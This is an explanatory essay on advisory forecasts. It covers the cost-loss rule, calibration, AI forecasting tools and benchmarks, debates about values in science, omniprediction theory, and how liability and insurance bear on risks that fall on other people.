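# Forecasts that advise and users who decide: separating prediction from decision in high-stakes risks

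## What an advisory forecast is and why the choice is left to the user

An advisory forecast is a probability of an outcome that a forecaster gives to someone who remains free to choose what to do. Weather services issue them every day, some courts receive them about defendants, and in the last two years several AI companies have begun selling them on almost any subject. The forecaster estimates how likely a harm is, and the user decides whether to run the risk.

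Suppose hydrologists put the chance that a river will flood a small town on Friday at 30%. They can give the mayor only that number. They can instead give her a recommendation, which names the action to take, such as evacuating, with or without the probability behind it. Or the town council may have already agreed that the buses leave whenever the forecast reaches 25%. This is a pre-agreed trigger, a forecast level that people choose before they know the forecast and that leads to a set action. Or a gate on the riverside road may close by itself at 25%, with no way for the mayor to open it, which makes it an automatic block.

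The hydrologists supply the facts in all four designs. The designs differ in who supplies the values, which here means deciding how bad a flood is compared with an unnecessary evacuation.

| Design | Who supplies the facts | Who supplies the values | What the mayor can still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | The hydrologists | The mayor | Anything |
| Recommendation | The hydrologists | The hydrologists, often without stating them | Refuse the advice |
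| Pre-agreed trigger | The hydrologists | The council, months earlier | Break the agreement, in public |
| Automatic block | The hydrologists | Whoever set the gate | Nothing, until someone resets the gate |

A mayor who hears only "evacuate" cannot tell whether the hydrologists think a flood is likely or think it is unlikely but would be very damaging. That is one reason for hydrologists to give only the probability of a flood. Another is that they are experts on rivers, with no special knowledge of how hard a night in a school gym is for a family with a newborn, and the town elected the mayor to weigh that sort of thing. Anyone can also check the hydrologists' probabilities over the years against whether the river flooded, whereas judging their advice to evacuate would first require agreement on how bad an unnecessary evacuation is.

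### Calibration and the cost-loss rule

The usual measure of a forecaster's record is calibration, the agreement between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. When a calibrated forecaster gives events a 10% chance, one in ten of them happens. Calibration is a property of a long record, so it is of very little use in judging a single forecast. If the forecast gives a 30% chance of a flood on Friday and the river stays within its banks, that doesn't make the forecast wrong, because there should be no flood on seven in ten such Fridays.

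To get from a probability to a decision, the user needs an action threshold, the probability at which she switches from one action to another. The simplest way to find it is the cost-loss rule. If a loss *L* has probability *p*, a user who does nothing loses *pL* on average. A user who protects pays the cost of protection, *C*, for certain and, if the protection works, loses nothing more. Protecting is therefore cheaper when *pL* > *C*, or *p* > *C*/*L*, so the threshold is *C*/*L*.

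Suppose a shopkeeper by the river has stock worth 100 and can move it for 25, so her threshold for moving it is 25%. If the forecast gives a 30% chance of flooding, she expects to lose 30 by leaving the stock where it is, so she pays the 25. Her neighbour also has stock worth 100, but it is heavy machinery that costs 75 to move, so his threshold is 75%. At 30%, he would be paying 75 to avoid an expected loss of 30, so he should leave it where it is. Both believe the forecast and reason correctly, but they make opposite decisions because their costs differ. If the hydrologists had given the whole street the same instruction, moving the stock would have cost him an average of 45 more than leaving it, and leaving it would have cost her an average of 5 more than moving it.

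The rule assumes that moving the stock saves all of it. If moving it saves only half, the shopkeeper's threshold doubles to 50%. The rule also treats a ruinous loss as merely a large one, so if one flood would bankrupt her, she should probably move the stock even when the chance of a flood is well below 25%. Finally, the rule assumes that the loss falls on the person deciding. A user whose choice harms other people can apply the rule correctly and still take a risk that the group as a whole would refuse.

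Calibration alone does not make a forecast useful. Suppose a river floods on 10 days in every 100, and the shopkeeper restocks after each flood. A forecaster who announces 10% every morning is perfectly calibrated, but the shopkeeper, whose threshold is 25%, never moves her stock and loses 1,000 over the hundred days. A better forecaster gives 50% on 20 of the days and 0% on the other 80, and all 10 floods come on days when he gave 50%. He is calibrated too, but now she moves her stock 20 times and pays 500 in all. Unlike the first forecaster, he has discrimination, the ability to tell the days that will bring a flood from the days that won't.

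### A river, a defendant and a launch

The river is an easy case because the shopkeeper can't make it rise or fall and has little to gain from fooling herself about it. Most users are in the same position with storms, earthquakes and most diseases in a neighbouring country. The argument for leaving the choice to users developed around hazards like these.

A judge who learns that a defendant has a 30% chance of reoffending is in a different position, because the forecast is about someone else's behaviour. The judge's decision can also change the probability. Detention lowers it for as long as it lasts, and supervision may lower it too. If the judge detains the defendant, nobody finds out what he would have done if released, so the record needed to check calibration is missing those cases. The defendant also bears most of the burden of "protection" but has no say in the threshold for imposing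 it.

The remaining use is the own-action forecast, a forecast of the harm that will follow if the user takes an action under consideration, such as launching a rocket, experimenting with a dangerous virus or releasing a product. The harm depends on whether the user goes ahead, so a useful forecast needs at least two numbers, the chance of harm with the action and the chance without it. The cost-loss rule is also reversed. If going ahead brings a gain of 25 and the possible loss is 100, the user should go ahead when the action adds less than 25 percentage points to the chance of the loss, and hold off when it adds more.

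A less mathematical difference may matter more. The user of an own-action forecast usually wants to go ahead, which is why the question came up. Unlike the shopkeeper, a launch director with a slipping schedule hopes for a particular forecast.

### From question to probability

Until recently, hardly anyone could get a good forecast about their own decisions. The best human forecasters, known as superforecasters, have outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026) cites a 2015 study by the psychologist Barbara Mellers and her colleagues, who found that superforecasters could judge events 300 days away as reliably as ordinary forecasters judged events 60 days away. But a forecast from them can cost more than $10,000 and take a week. FutureSearch, one of several start-ups that sell AI forecasts,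 produces one in ten minutes for a few dollars.

Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt (2025), in *AI Tools for Existential Security*, had already argued for using such tools on the gravest risks. They said that good forecasts, above all of new technologies, would help people prepare, and that a system with a strong enough record might give rival parties shared expectations. So far, most of the demand has been for other uses. One founder told Hürriyet Daily News (*Startups are betting on AI to predict the future*, 2026) that hedge funds are normally the quickest buyers. But the British start-up Mantic has also worked for the British government, and it supplies a large American company with scenarios of coming regulation.

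The blogger Scott Alexander tried FutureSearch's tool for Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (July 2026), and his trial shows fairly well how such a forecast is made. He wanted to know whether a new philanthropic project to end the common cold would succeed. That question was too loose to score, so he asked how likely it was that the rate of respiratory infections in the United States would halve by 2040. The tool ran a large language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT and Claude, through a long research routine that builders call a scaffold. Within two minutes it had started three subordinate agents and gone through 16 websites. After five minutes it returned 7%, with 212 sources and a list of reasons: more than 200 viruses cause colds, few people would keep up regular nasal sprays against a mild illness, and the country does not count colds well enough to confirm a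 halving. The forecast cost $8. A rival tool from the start-up Preseen gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster said 5 to 10%. Their agreement is encouraging, but nobody can check the forecasts until 2040.

Builders differ mostly in how they turn sources into a forecast. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (2026) describes Cassi AI's method. Its system generates sub-questions and search queries, then filters the results for relevance and freshness. Several models forecast from that material, and another model analyses their reasoning and produces the final figure.

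An early public example appeared in September 2024, when the Center for AI Safety, an American research organisation, released a forecasting bot called FiveThirtyNine. *Superhuman Automated Forecasting* (Phan, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) describes the bot as a single chain of instructions to GPT-4o, then OpenAI's main model. The bot searched for news, listed reasons for and against, weighed them, adjusted for negative and sensational news coverage, and checked its first probability before giving a final one. On 177 past questions from the forecasting platform Metaculus, it scored 87.7% accuracy, give or take 1.4 points, against 87.0% for the crowd of human forecasters. The team called this superhuman, reasoning that crowds mostly beat individuals.

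Critics immediately challenged that word. The test used questions whose answers already existed, so articles from after the event might have slipped through the date filter. A researcher on an earlier, larger study reported that the result did not hold up on other questions. The bot's Brier score, which is the average squared gap between the probability and what happened (lower is better), was 0.0999, worse than the crowd's 0.0952. It improved to 0.0934 only after a statistical correction that the team had not applied to the crowd. Two weeks before Jimmy Carter's hundredth birthday, the public version gave him a 35% chance of reaching it, while traders on a prediction market gave him 95%. It also rated a 100-metre sprint in under 7 seconds about ten times likelier than one in under 8. Errors about very unlikely events are serious for this subject, since the worst risks tend to have very low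 probabilities.

Phan and colleagues published a long list of the bot's limits alongside it. It did poorly on very recent events, its probabilities were not always consistent, and it would produce a number even for a question that made no sense. They had not designed it for personal matters. They also warned that users might defer too much to its forecasts or neglect unlikely disasters, and that some forecasts could come true because people act on them.

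### How accurate the tools are now

A fairer test uses questions that nobody can answer yet. Metaculus (2026) launched such a test, FutureEval, in February and projected then that AI models would pass its professional forecasters by the middle of 2027. They may do so sooner. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), published on 1 December, compared ten of those professionals with the ten best bots. The humans finished ahead by 0.26 points a question. If the two teams were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least that big about 93% of the time. The gap had been 20.03 points in the second quarter of 2025 and 1.25 in the spring of 2026.

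The same results also give buyers reason to be careful, since four of the ten professionals still beat every bot when ranked individually. A team of all 274 bots trailed the humans by 12.08 points, so a user who picks an AI forecaster at random is getting a much worse one than the headline result suggests.

Bots have also won some contests. Preseen's bot beat every human in Market Pulse, a Metaculus competition confined to finance, as Astral Codex Ten reported in July. On 5 September 2026, according to Hindustan Times, an AI won the broader Metaculus Cup for the first time, and others came second and fifth. In July, forecasters on Metaculus had given a bot a 15% chance of winning that cup, though a single win doesn't show that their forecast was wrong. Jeffrey Liang, a self-described polymath in Texas, built the winning bot in less than 150 hours for a couple of thousand dollars. However,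 the human entrants were not necessarily the best in the world, and the cup's questions extend only about four months ahead.

The strongest claim that AI matches superforecasters comes from ForecastBench, a running comparison by the Forecasting Research Institute. In July, the institute announced that several AI systems had become statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* (2026) disputed this. Good Judgment sells human forecasts and so has an interest in the answer, but the institute concedes its main complaint, which is that the superforecasters last took the test in 2024 and later comparisons rest on extrapolation. Good Judgment adds that the superforecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, unlike when they work for clients.

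Its other criticism is that models may copy market prices. Many ForecastBench questions include the current price from a prediction market, and forecasts from an earlier model, GPT-4.5, followed those prices almost exactly, with a correlation of 0.994. Dominus (2026) examined all 527 entrants as of 11 August and found none that reliably beat the price it was given. The superforecasters didn't either, so this doesn't prove that humans are better. But it matters for own-action forecasts, because a company deciding whether to release a product has no market price to use.

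Taken together, the comparisons put the best tools roughly level with the best people on public questions that resolve within months.

### A probability for each option

Questions in contests of this kind are mostly about what will happen. Someone facing a decision wants to know what would happen under each option, and in 2026 the companies began to sell those forecasts as well. FutureSearch's *Decision*, the guide to one such tool, explains that the user writes one question about an outcome and lists between 2 and 50 alternatives. The tool researches them jointly and returns a probability for each, with its reasons. A funder might ask whether a laboratory will publish its study before 2028 if it receives nothing, $300,000 or $2 million. The three probabilities need not add up to 100%, because each assumes a different amount of funding. The funder still decides whether the extra chance of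 publication is worth the extra $1.7 million.

The guide sharply distinguishes an ordinary conditional forecast, which estimates what is likely in cases where something happens, from a decision forecast, which estimates what the choice itself would cause. The two can support opposite choices. Companies tend to delay a release when they have found something wrong with the product, so delayed products might have more accidents than those released on time, even if every delay prevented some. A manager who read the conditional forecast as advice would conclude that delay is dangerous. FutureSearch therefore has its tool reason about mechanisms and ignore what the choice would reveal about the situation. It also states the default assumptions, such as that the user acts soon and that other people react realistically. Letting users replace these assumptions is sensible, but it also lets those who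 dislike the answer change the assumptions in search of one they prefer.

Nobody knows how good these forecasts are. Alexander put the question to researchers at the Forecasting Research Institute for Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (November 2026). About a year earlier, the institute had found that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones, and the researchers thought the tools still trailed the top superforecasters on conditional questions. Causal forecasts are even harder to check, because the option the user rejects never plays out. To get around this, the institute has AI systems forecast games of Freeciv, a clone of the strategy game Civilization, in which a researcher can reload a saved game, change only one thing and see what follows. Cassi, by contrast, is confident in its conditional forecasts and already sells them to institutions,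 according to Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 461*. Those sales are some evidence that the forecasts are useful, but judging their accuracy still requires a calibration record.

So the tools have their best record on things the user cannot influence, like the river, and almost no record on the user's own actions. Forecasts many years ahead are also largely untested, and both human and machine forecasters have repeatedly underestimated the progress of AI. Even so, Metaculus's newer Autocast tool takes almost any question, and Hanania, in *A New AI Forecasting Tool, BAAJA, and Spanish Elections*, used it to estimate the chance that AI will kill 80% of humanity by 2100.

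Writing in Astral Codex Ten, Alexander would extend the division of labour into private life. Companies now train their assistants to avoid opinions on contested matters, and he thinks forecasts could let an assistant be useful on such matters without preaching. If a user asked whether to marry a particular person, the assistant would go through whatever messages the user let it see and reply with something like an 85% chance of divorce within five years, rather than a yes or a no. He considers this the least offensive and most useful form that an AI's opinions about a person's life could take.

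The probability of divorce within five years would still leave a lot out. Choosing that outcome to forecast is already a judgement about what counts as a failed marriage. The user also has no figure for the alternative, which might be a happier marriage to someone else or no marriage at all. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (August 2026), by a forecaster who works with Preseen, makes the general point that decision makers rarely know what to do with the probability of one outcome on its own. They need to know why the outcome is likely and what would make it less likely. AI tools can at least answer follow-up questions at a price most people can afford, which a panel of superforecasters cannot.

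Even then, the user has to accept an unwelcome answer. Alexander asked two of the tools about a treaty between the United States and China to slow down AI, a cause his own movement had been putting money and effort into. FutureSearch's tool gave the treaty a 1% chance, and Preseen's gave it 2.2%. He decided that the tools probably weren't good at this kind of question, but admitted, "I still reject them the first time they really challenge my worldview." His excuse was respectable, since AI experts have in the past beaten superforecasters at predicting the course of AI, but he looked for it only after he had seen the forecasts.

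## Theory: when one forecast can serve every user

The theory of advisory forecasts starts with a user who believes the probability she receives, knows her own costs and acts on both. It mostly leaves out the trouble that users like Alexander have in accepting a forecast they dislike.

She follows the standard rule for choosing under uncertainty, which is to maximize expected utility. For each action, she multiplies the value of every possible result by its probability and adds up the products. She then picks the action with the highest total. Her beliefs appear only in the probabilities and her wishes only in the values, so somebody else can supply the probabilities.

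The philosopher Richard Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, gave the example of ice on Lake Carnegie. A skater thinks the ice is four times as likely to hold as to break. If she values an afternoon's skating as much as she dislikes a soaking, weighting each outcome by its odds gives 4 − 1 = 3, so she skates. For someone with a weak chest, a soaking would be ten times worse. At the same odds his total is 4 − 10 = −6, so he should stay on the bank. Whoever measured the ice can give both people the same odds without knowing how harmful a soaking would be to either.

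*Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (2025) proves that calibrated forecasts are enough for this to work, even if the forecaster doesn't know the true probability. If the forecast is all the shopkeeper knows, she can't tell the days with a 30% forecast apart. Because the forecasts are calibrated, the river floods on 30% of those days, so the best single action for all of them is the one she would choose if each really carried a 30% risk. The same reasoning applies to anyone else, whatever their costs.

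Poor calibration, by contrast, harms only some users. Hu and Wu (2024), in *Calibration Error for Decision Making*, consider a forecaster who says 40% when the true frequency is 20%, and 60% when it is 80%. On the 40% days, the shopkeeper, whose threshold is 25%, pays 25 to avoid an average loss of 20. On the 60% days, her neighbour, whose threshold is 75%, doesn't move his machinery and loses 80 on average, when he could have paid 75 to move it. A user with a threshold of 50% would decide correctly every time. Hu and Wu therefore measure miscalibration by the most that any user could gain from corrected forecasts.

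*Is This Predictor More Informative than Another?* (2025) raises the question of whether a calibrated forecaster always serves users better than a miscalibrated one, and the river example shows that the answer is no. Suppose a forecaster says 30% on each of the 10 days that bring a flood and 0% on the other 90. He is badly calibrated, but the shopkeeper moves her stock on only the 10 flood days and pays 250, against 1,000 with the calibrated forecaster who says 10% every morning. Her neighbour gains nothing from either forecaster until someone points out that a flood has followed every 30% forecast.

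The proof also assumes that the user knows nothing relevant that the forecaster doesn't. Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025) say in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* that people rarely state this condition. Suppose an upstream dam has its gates open on a third of the days when the forecast gives a 30% chance of flooding, and that the river floods on 90% of those open-gate days and on none of the others. The forecast is calibrated, but a shopkeeper who can see the dam should ignore the forecast and watch the gates. Hullman and colleagues have in mind doctors who meet the patient and judges who see the defendant. Own-action forecasts probably have this problem more often than any other kind, because a company considering a launch has test results that an outside forecaster has never seen. Ideally the forecast would use both the forecaster's information and the user's.

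### What a single warning leaves out

The meteorologists Allan Murphy and David Richardson used the cost-loss rule to compare forecasts for users with different costs. A small example shows why a plain warning can't suit everyone. Over 100 days, a calibrated forecaster gives a 60% chance of a flood on 10 days, and floods occur on 6 of them. He gives a 20% chance on another 20 days, with floods on 4, and 0% on the remaining 70. Three shops each have stock worth 100, which the owner replaces after every flood. The shops differ only in the cost of moving the stock for a day.

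| Cost of moving the stock | Total cost if the owner uses the probabilities | Total cost if she obeys a warning issued only at 60% | Total cost if she obeys a warning issued at 20% and above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 300 | 500 | 300 |
| 25 | 650 | 650 | 750 |
| 75 | 1,000 | 1,150 | 2,250 |

The first shop wants the weather office to warn at a probability of 20%, and the second wants it to warn at 60%. The third does best to ignore the warnings. Given the probabilities instead of warnings, each shop reaches the lowest cost this forecaster's information allows.

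An owner who knows the warnings' record can do better than by always obeying them, but the improvement is limited. If the office warns only when the chance of a flood is 60%, floods follow 60% of the warnings and come on 4 of the 90 other days, or about 4.4%. A warning can change an owner's decision only if her threshold lies between those two figures. Even then, an owner with a threshold of 10% cannot tell the 20% days from the 0% days, which costs her 200.

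Real users are often less keen on probabilities than this suggests. According to the National Research Council's *Uncertainty in Decision Making* (2006), most customers in a survey for America's National Weather Service wanted to know how uncertain a forecast was, but were much less interested in receiving probabilities. Some road agencies preferred a plain forecast because they treat the roads whenever there is any chance of rain or snow. Their threshold for acting is close to zero, so they respond the same way to a 10% chance as to a 60% chance. Clients of a large private forecasting company often asked what the forecaster would do in their place, and a forecaster who knows a client's costs can reasonably recommend a decision.

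### Do scientists have to make value judgements?

Philosophers had this argument about science in general. Richard Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that scientists cannot do their job without making value judgements. He reasoned that their job includes accepting or rejecting hypotheses, and because evidence never completely proves a hypothesis, they have to decide whether the evidence is strong enough to accept it. That depends on how bad a mistake would be. We want far more evidence that a drug doesn't contain a lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects.

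He also wondered how low the probability of an uncontrollable chain reaction had to be for the Manhattan Project physicists to set off the first atomic bomb, and whether anyone had asked them for that threshold. This was an own-action forecast with very high stakes, and the forecasters and users worked on the same project.

Jeffrey agreed that accepting a hypothesis involves values, so he argued that scientists shouldn't do it. Suppose tests make it fairly probable that a batch of polio vaccine contains no live virus. A physician wants to give it to a child, and a vet wants to give it to a monkey. The probability might be high enough for the monkey but too low for the child, so a scientist who declares the vaccine safe or unsafe gives one of them the wrong advice. Applying the strictest standard everywhere would be wrong for every less demanding use, and someone who studies a general law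 of nature can't list all its uses. If the scientist instead tells the physician and the vet the probability, each can decide whether to use the vaccine.

Rudner had anticipated this reply. He wrote that a scientist who reports a probability of 90% has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 90%, and accepting it still requires a value judgement. Jeffrey answered that scientists should not accept that hypothesis any more than other hypotheses. But he admitted that nobody had a satisfactory theory of such probabilities, that physics textbooks print Maxwell's equations without a probability, and that Rudner's objection was among the most serious. He allowed that these difficulties might defeat his own view, though he thought Rudner's picture of science would fail anyway.

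The objection matters in practice because the forecaster must judge from the stakes how long to research a question, before there is any probability to report. Somebody decided that about five minutes of research was enough for Alexander's question about the common cold, and it probably was, since he asked out of curiosity. A laboratory about to modify a dangerous virus should want a longer search, because a mistake would be much worse.

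Heather Douglas is the best-known philosopher who later took Rudner's side. She points to choices that scientists make during research, such as how toxicologists should classify doubtful results. Counting every doubtful tissue sample as a tumour will raise more false alarms about the chemical, while counting none will miss more real dangers. Either choice affects the probability in a way that users can't see. In *The Role of Values in Expert Reasoning*, she argues that philosophers should replace the ideal of value-free science with one that protects what is good about expert reasoning. The field has largely moved towards her view. Stamenkovic (2024) describes a clear shift in recent decades to giving values more influence at every stage of research.

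Gregor Betz has defended Jeffrey's side, arguing that scientists can avoid arbitrary choices by being open about what they don't know. The toxicologists, for example, could report that the risk is 7% if none of the doubtful samples are tumours and 12% if all of them are. Betz takes the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) as his model. But the IPCC also has to put its findings into set phrases, and by its convention "likely" means a chance of at least 66%. An adviser whose estimate is "65%, give or take a few points" still has to choose whether to use the word, and the consequences of misleading the reader seem relevant to that choice. In *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, Steele revives Rudner's conclusion for people who advise governments, based partly on this kind of pressure to communicate in a required form.

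*Making Uncertainties Explicit* argues that Jeffrey's division of labour is achievable where the choice of method adds little uncertainty and nobody is likely to manipulate or misunderstand the forecast. This seems to be the fairest settlement. The first condition is easily met for a river with a century of gauge readings, but not for a new technology, where two careful forecasters using different methods can reach very different results. The second is harder to meet when users want to go ahead, because they have a reason to misunderstand the forecast.

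### The values in the question

Even if a forecaster makes no value judgements, someone still has to choose the question, including which outcome to forecast, and that choice involves values. For example, the chance that a river overflows its banks on Friday may be 30%, while the chance that water enters anyone's home is 4%. A mayor who hears only the first figure may evacuate people from houses that stay dry, while one who hears only the second may overlook a farmer whose sheep graze by the river.

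The time horizon matters just as much. A 5% chance of a flood each year means a 40% chance of at least one in ten years, if the years are independent. Both figures describe the same risk, but a developer selling new houses would rather quote the annual one because it looks smaller.

The forecast also depends on the reference class, the set of past cases that the forecaster treats as comparable. Suppose a river has flooded in 8 of the last 100 years, but in 4 of the 20 years since a town upstream paved over its fields. The estimated chance of a flood is 8% a year from the long record and 20% from the recent one, so a user with a threshold of 10% would act only on the second estimate. Which record to use is mostly a question of fact, because the recent one is the better guide if the paving causes the floods. But 20 years is a small sample, and a forecaster who can't be sure which record to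 trust has to consider which mistake would be worse, which is the problem Rudner raised.

Carrier (2021), in *What Does Good Science-Based Advice to Politics Look Like?*, accepts that values have to determine which questions and evidence matter, but he thinks society has the right to choose those values. He proposes that advisers state the values as separate premises, without endorsing them, and work out several policy packages for people with different goals. A forecaster can do the equivalent by answering several versions of the question. That used to be expensive, but a forecast now costs a few dollars, so the mayor can get forecasts for the riverbank, the homes and the sheep, both for this Friday and for the next ten years.

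### Decision calibration and omniprediction

Since 2021, computer scientists have proved theorems about how far one forecast can serve many users when the forecasting model is imperfect.

Decision calibration deals with forecasts that have more than two possible outcomes. Suppose a model uses a photograph of a patient's skin to estimate the probability of each of seven conditions. The model is fully calibrated if, among all the patients who receive the same seven probabilities, the conditions occur in those proportions. But the number of possible lists of probabilities grows exponentially with the number of conditions, and so does the amount of data needed to check them.

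Zhao, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrating Predictions to Decisions*, noticed that a clinic doesn't need all this, because it chooses among a few actions, such as treating the patient or sending her home, and an error matters only if it affects that choice. Their method searches for the weights on different mistakes that make the forecasts most misleading. It then sorts the patients by the action a clinic with those weights would take, shifts each group's forecasts by the group's average error, and repeats until the worst remaining error is small. The data needed grow only polynomially with the number of conditions and actions, which makes the method feasible.

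Any user choosing among no more than a fixed number of actions then gets two guarantees. She can't do better by acting as if she had someone else's losses, and she can calculate her average loss in advance. Zhao and colleagues tested the method on a public collection of skin images. Before the correction, a clinic choosing between treatment and no treatment would generally have lost much more than the forecasts implied. Afterwards, the expected and actual losses almost matched. The decisions improved only slightly, so the clinic would mainly have gained a more accurate estimate of its losses. The benefits were smaller on a harder set of images with 1,000 categories.

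Both guarantees apply to averages over many patients, and Zhao and colleagues warn against promising any single patient a good result. This is a serious limitation when someone makes a decision only once. A model can also pass the test by predicting the overall frequencies for every patient, like the forecaster who says 10% every morning, so users need to check its accuracy as well.

The other idea is omniprediction. Gopalan, Kalai and colleagues (2021), in *Omnipredictors*, asked whether forecasters could train one model before they know anyone's costs and still do about as well for each user as a model built specially for her. Let *x* be the information about a case, *y* whether the harm happens, and *p*(*x*) the forecast. A user's loss function ℓ gives her loss for each action and outcome, and *k*<sub>ℓ</sub> turns a probability into her best action, as the cost-loss rule does. The model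 is an omnipredictor if, for every loss function in some broad class,

E[ℓ(*k*<sub>ℓ</sub>(*p*(*x*)), *y*)] ≤ min<sub>*h*∈*H*</sub> E[ℓ(*h*(*x*), *y*)] + ε.

Here *H* is a family of simpler rules, such as all rules that add up a patient's test results with different weights. The left side is the user's average loss if she applies her own costs to the shared forecast. The right side is her average loss with the rule in *H* that is best for her, plus a small error ε.

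Gopalan and colleagues showed that multicalibration is enough to achieve this. A multicalibrated model is calibrated within each of many overlapping groups, such as smokers, women over 60 and women over 60 who smoke. Researchers had developed the idea to make forecasts fair, and its definition doesn't involve anyone's losses. The 2021 result covered users with convex losses, which roughly means that each further step away from the best action adds at least as much loss as the one before. It also required that small changes in the action never cause sudden jumps in the loss.

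Serving every user with one forecast originally required a great deal of data. With one method from 2023, the number of cases needed grew as 1/ε¹⁰, where ε is the error, whereas serving a single known user takes about 1/ε². Halving the error would therefore have required 1,024 times as many cases instead of 4 times as many. *Near-Optimal Algorithms for Omniprediction* (Okoroafor, Kleinberg and Kim, 2025) removed almost all of this extra data requirement and extended the guarantee to a much wider class of losses. However, its model makes some forecasts by chance, so two identical patients could receive different probabilities, which is hard to audit and harder to explain to the patients. *Optimal Deterministic Multicalibration and Omniprediction* (Noarov and Roth, 2026) has since shown how to remove the randomness without substantially more data.

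So in principle, serving everyone is now only slightly harder than serving one person. But the guarantee compares the model only with the rules in *H*, and if those are all poor, the omnipredictor may be poor too. The proofs also require a large sample of comparable cases with known outcomes, which a hospital has but a company about to release a new kind of product doesn't.

### When the model should know the decision

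In the usual sequence, which operations researchers call "predict, then optimize", one model forecasts and a separate calculation picks the action. Some of these researchers argue that an imperfect model leads to better decisions if its builders train it for the decision from the start.

Suppose light, medium and heavy rain are equally common and bring a flood 10%, 10% and 70% of the time. The hydrologists' model must raise its forecast by the same amount from light to medium rain as from medium to heavy. The best fit by squared error is 0%, 30% and 60%. In medium rain, the shopkeeper sees 30%, which is above her threshold, and pays 25 to avoid an average loss of 10. She would be better off with a model that gave 0%, 20% and 40%. Its forecasts have a larger squared error, but they lead her to the best choice in each case, which is to move the stock only in heavy rain.

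However, a third shop, with a threshold of 55%, does well with the first model but badly with the second. In heavy rain, the second model would give it a probability of 40%, so it would leave its stock in place and lose 15 more on average than if it had moved the stock. No model of this crude form can serve both shops without giving a negative probability in light rain.

Recalibration solves this problem. Anyone with the records can see that the river floods on 10% of the days that get a 30% forecast, and can correct the figure. But Gopalan and colleagues give an example in which recalibration fails. In a river version of their example, the chance of a flood is the rain divided by the sum of the rain and the river's spare capacity. The shopkeeper should move her stock whenever the rain exceeds a third of the spare capacity, while her neighbour should wait until it exceeds three times the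 spare capacity. If a model can only produce a score by adding rain and capacity with fixed weights, then weights that put the days in the right order for her put them in the wrong order for him. Recalibration changes the probability attached to each score, but it can't give different probabilities to two days with the same score.

Gopalan and colleagues propose a richer model, an omnipredictor, which handles this example almost perfectly but can't be one of the simple weighted sums. The right approach therefore seems to depend on resources. Training for the decision makes sense with little data, a simple model and a single known user. A public forecaster with many users should put its effort into a better model, since tuning the model for one user may harm the others.

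Another reason for caution applies when the user's choice endangers other people. If a company trains a forecasting model to minimize its own costs, the model will be most accurate where errors cost the company most, which may not be where they do the most harm to others.

### When the harm falls on other people

Suppose a project would earn a company 10, and an accident would cost society 1,000, of which the company would bear 20. The company's private threshold, the highest accident risk at which the project is worthwhile for the company alone, is 10/20, or 50%. The social threshold, which counts harm to everyone, is 10/1,000, or 1%.

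Now a perfectly accurate forecaster puts the chance of an accident at 5%. The company expects to gain 10 and lose 1, so it goes ahead and is 9 better off on average. Everyone else loses 49 on average, so society as a whole loses 40, even though nobody misread the forecast or miscalculated.

A better forecast can make things worse. If the company had wrongly guessed that the risk was 60%, it would have stayed at home and no one would have been hurt. Whenever the true risk is between 1% and 50%, telling the company the truth can only remove mistakes that were protecting other people. The forecaster could apply the social threshold and recommend "don't", but that wouldn't solve the problem either, because the company could still refuse and would have 9 reasons to do so.

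None of the theorems above helps, because they all take the user's losses as given. The losses have to change, and the obvious way to change them is liability. If the company must pay for all the harm it causes, an accident costs it 1,000, its private threshold falls to 1%, and an advisory forecast is enough again.

In practice, liability usually covers less than the full harm. If the company owns only 200, it can't lose more than that, so its threshold is 5%. At a risk of 4%, it would still go ahead and gain 2 on average, while society would lose 30. If victims manage to prove their case only half the time, even a company that could pay in full has a threshold of about 2%. Courts can instead ask whether going ahead was careless. An advisory forecast in the company's files would make that much easier to judge, but this would also give the company a good reason never to ask for one.

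Liability can also make a company too cautious. If the project is a vaccine that would bring other people benefits worth 90, the total gain is 100 and the social threshold is 10%. A company that has to pay for every accident but keeps only a tenth of the benefit will still abandon the project once the risk of an accident passes 1%, and people will go without the vaccine.

Compulsory insurance addresses the problem of a company that can't pay for the harm it causes others, because the company must pay a premium based on the forecast before it acts. Suppose it must insure against the 980 that an accident would cost other people. At a risk of 5%, a fair premium is 49, far more than the project earns, so the company cancels it. At 0.5%, the premium is 4.90 and the company's own expected loss is 0.10, which leaves it with an expected gain of 5, the same as society's.

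This works only if the premium depends on the forecast. With a flat premium of 3, the company would go ahead at any risk up to 35%, and if the policy also covered its own loss of 20, it would go ahead at any risk. The insurer also needs enough money to pay claims. It can pay 980 for a burst dam, but it could not cover a pandemic that killed millions, and no one would be left to claim after human extinction. For risks of that size, neither liability nor insurance can bring the private threshold down to the social one, so someone with the power to stop the project has to set a limit.

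## Theory: how selective use changes the error of a forecast

The company in the last example received one accurate forecast and believed it. A real company can ask again, ask someone else, or act only on the forecasts it likes. Selective use means consulting, believing, showing or acting on forecasts more readily when they favour what the user wants. If the forecasts are calibrated, acting only on the low ones does not by itself make them less reliable.

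Suppose a calibrated forecaster assesses 1,000 projects and gives 400 of them a 1% chance of disaster, 400 a 5% chance and 200 a 20% chance. A company that goes ahead with all of them should expect 4 + 20 + 40 = 64 disasters. If it goes ahead only with the 400 projects at 1%, it should expect 4 disasters, as the forecaster predicted. Choosing projects because their forecasts were favourable has not made those forecasts less accurate.

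This works because choosing among groups of projects with different forecasts can't change the frequency of disaster within any group. Let *p* be the forecast, and let *Y* = 1 if a disaster follows. If the forecaster is calibrated, P(*Y* = 1 | *p*) = *p*. If the decision *S* to go ahead depends only on *p*, then P(*Y* = 1 | *p*, *S*) = *p* as well. The same holds if the decision also depends on a coin toss or the director's mood, as long as these are unrelated to the outcome once *p* is known.

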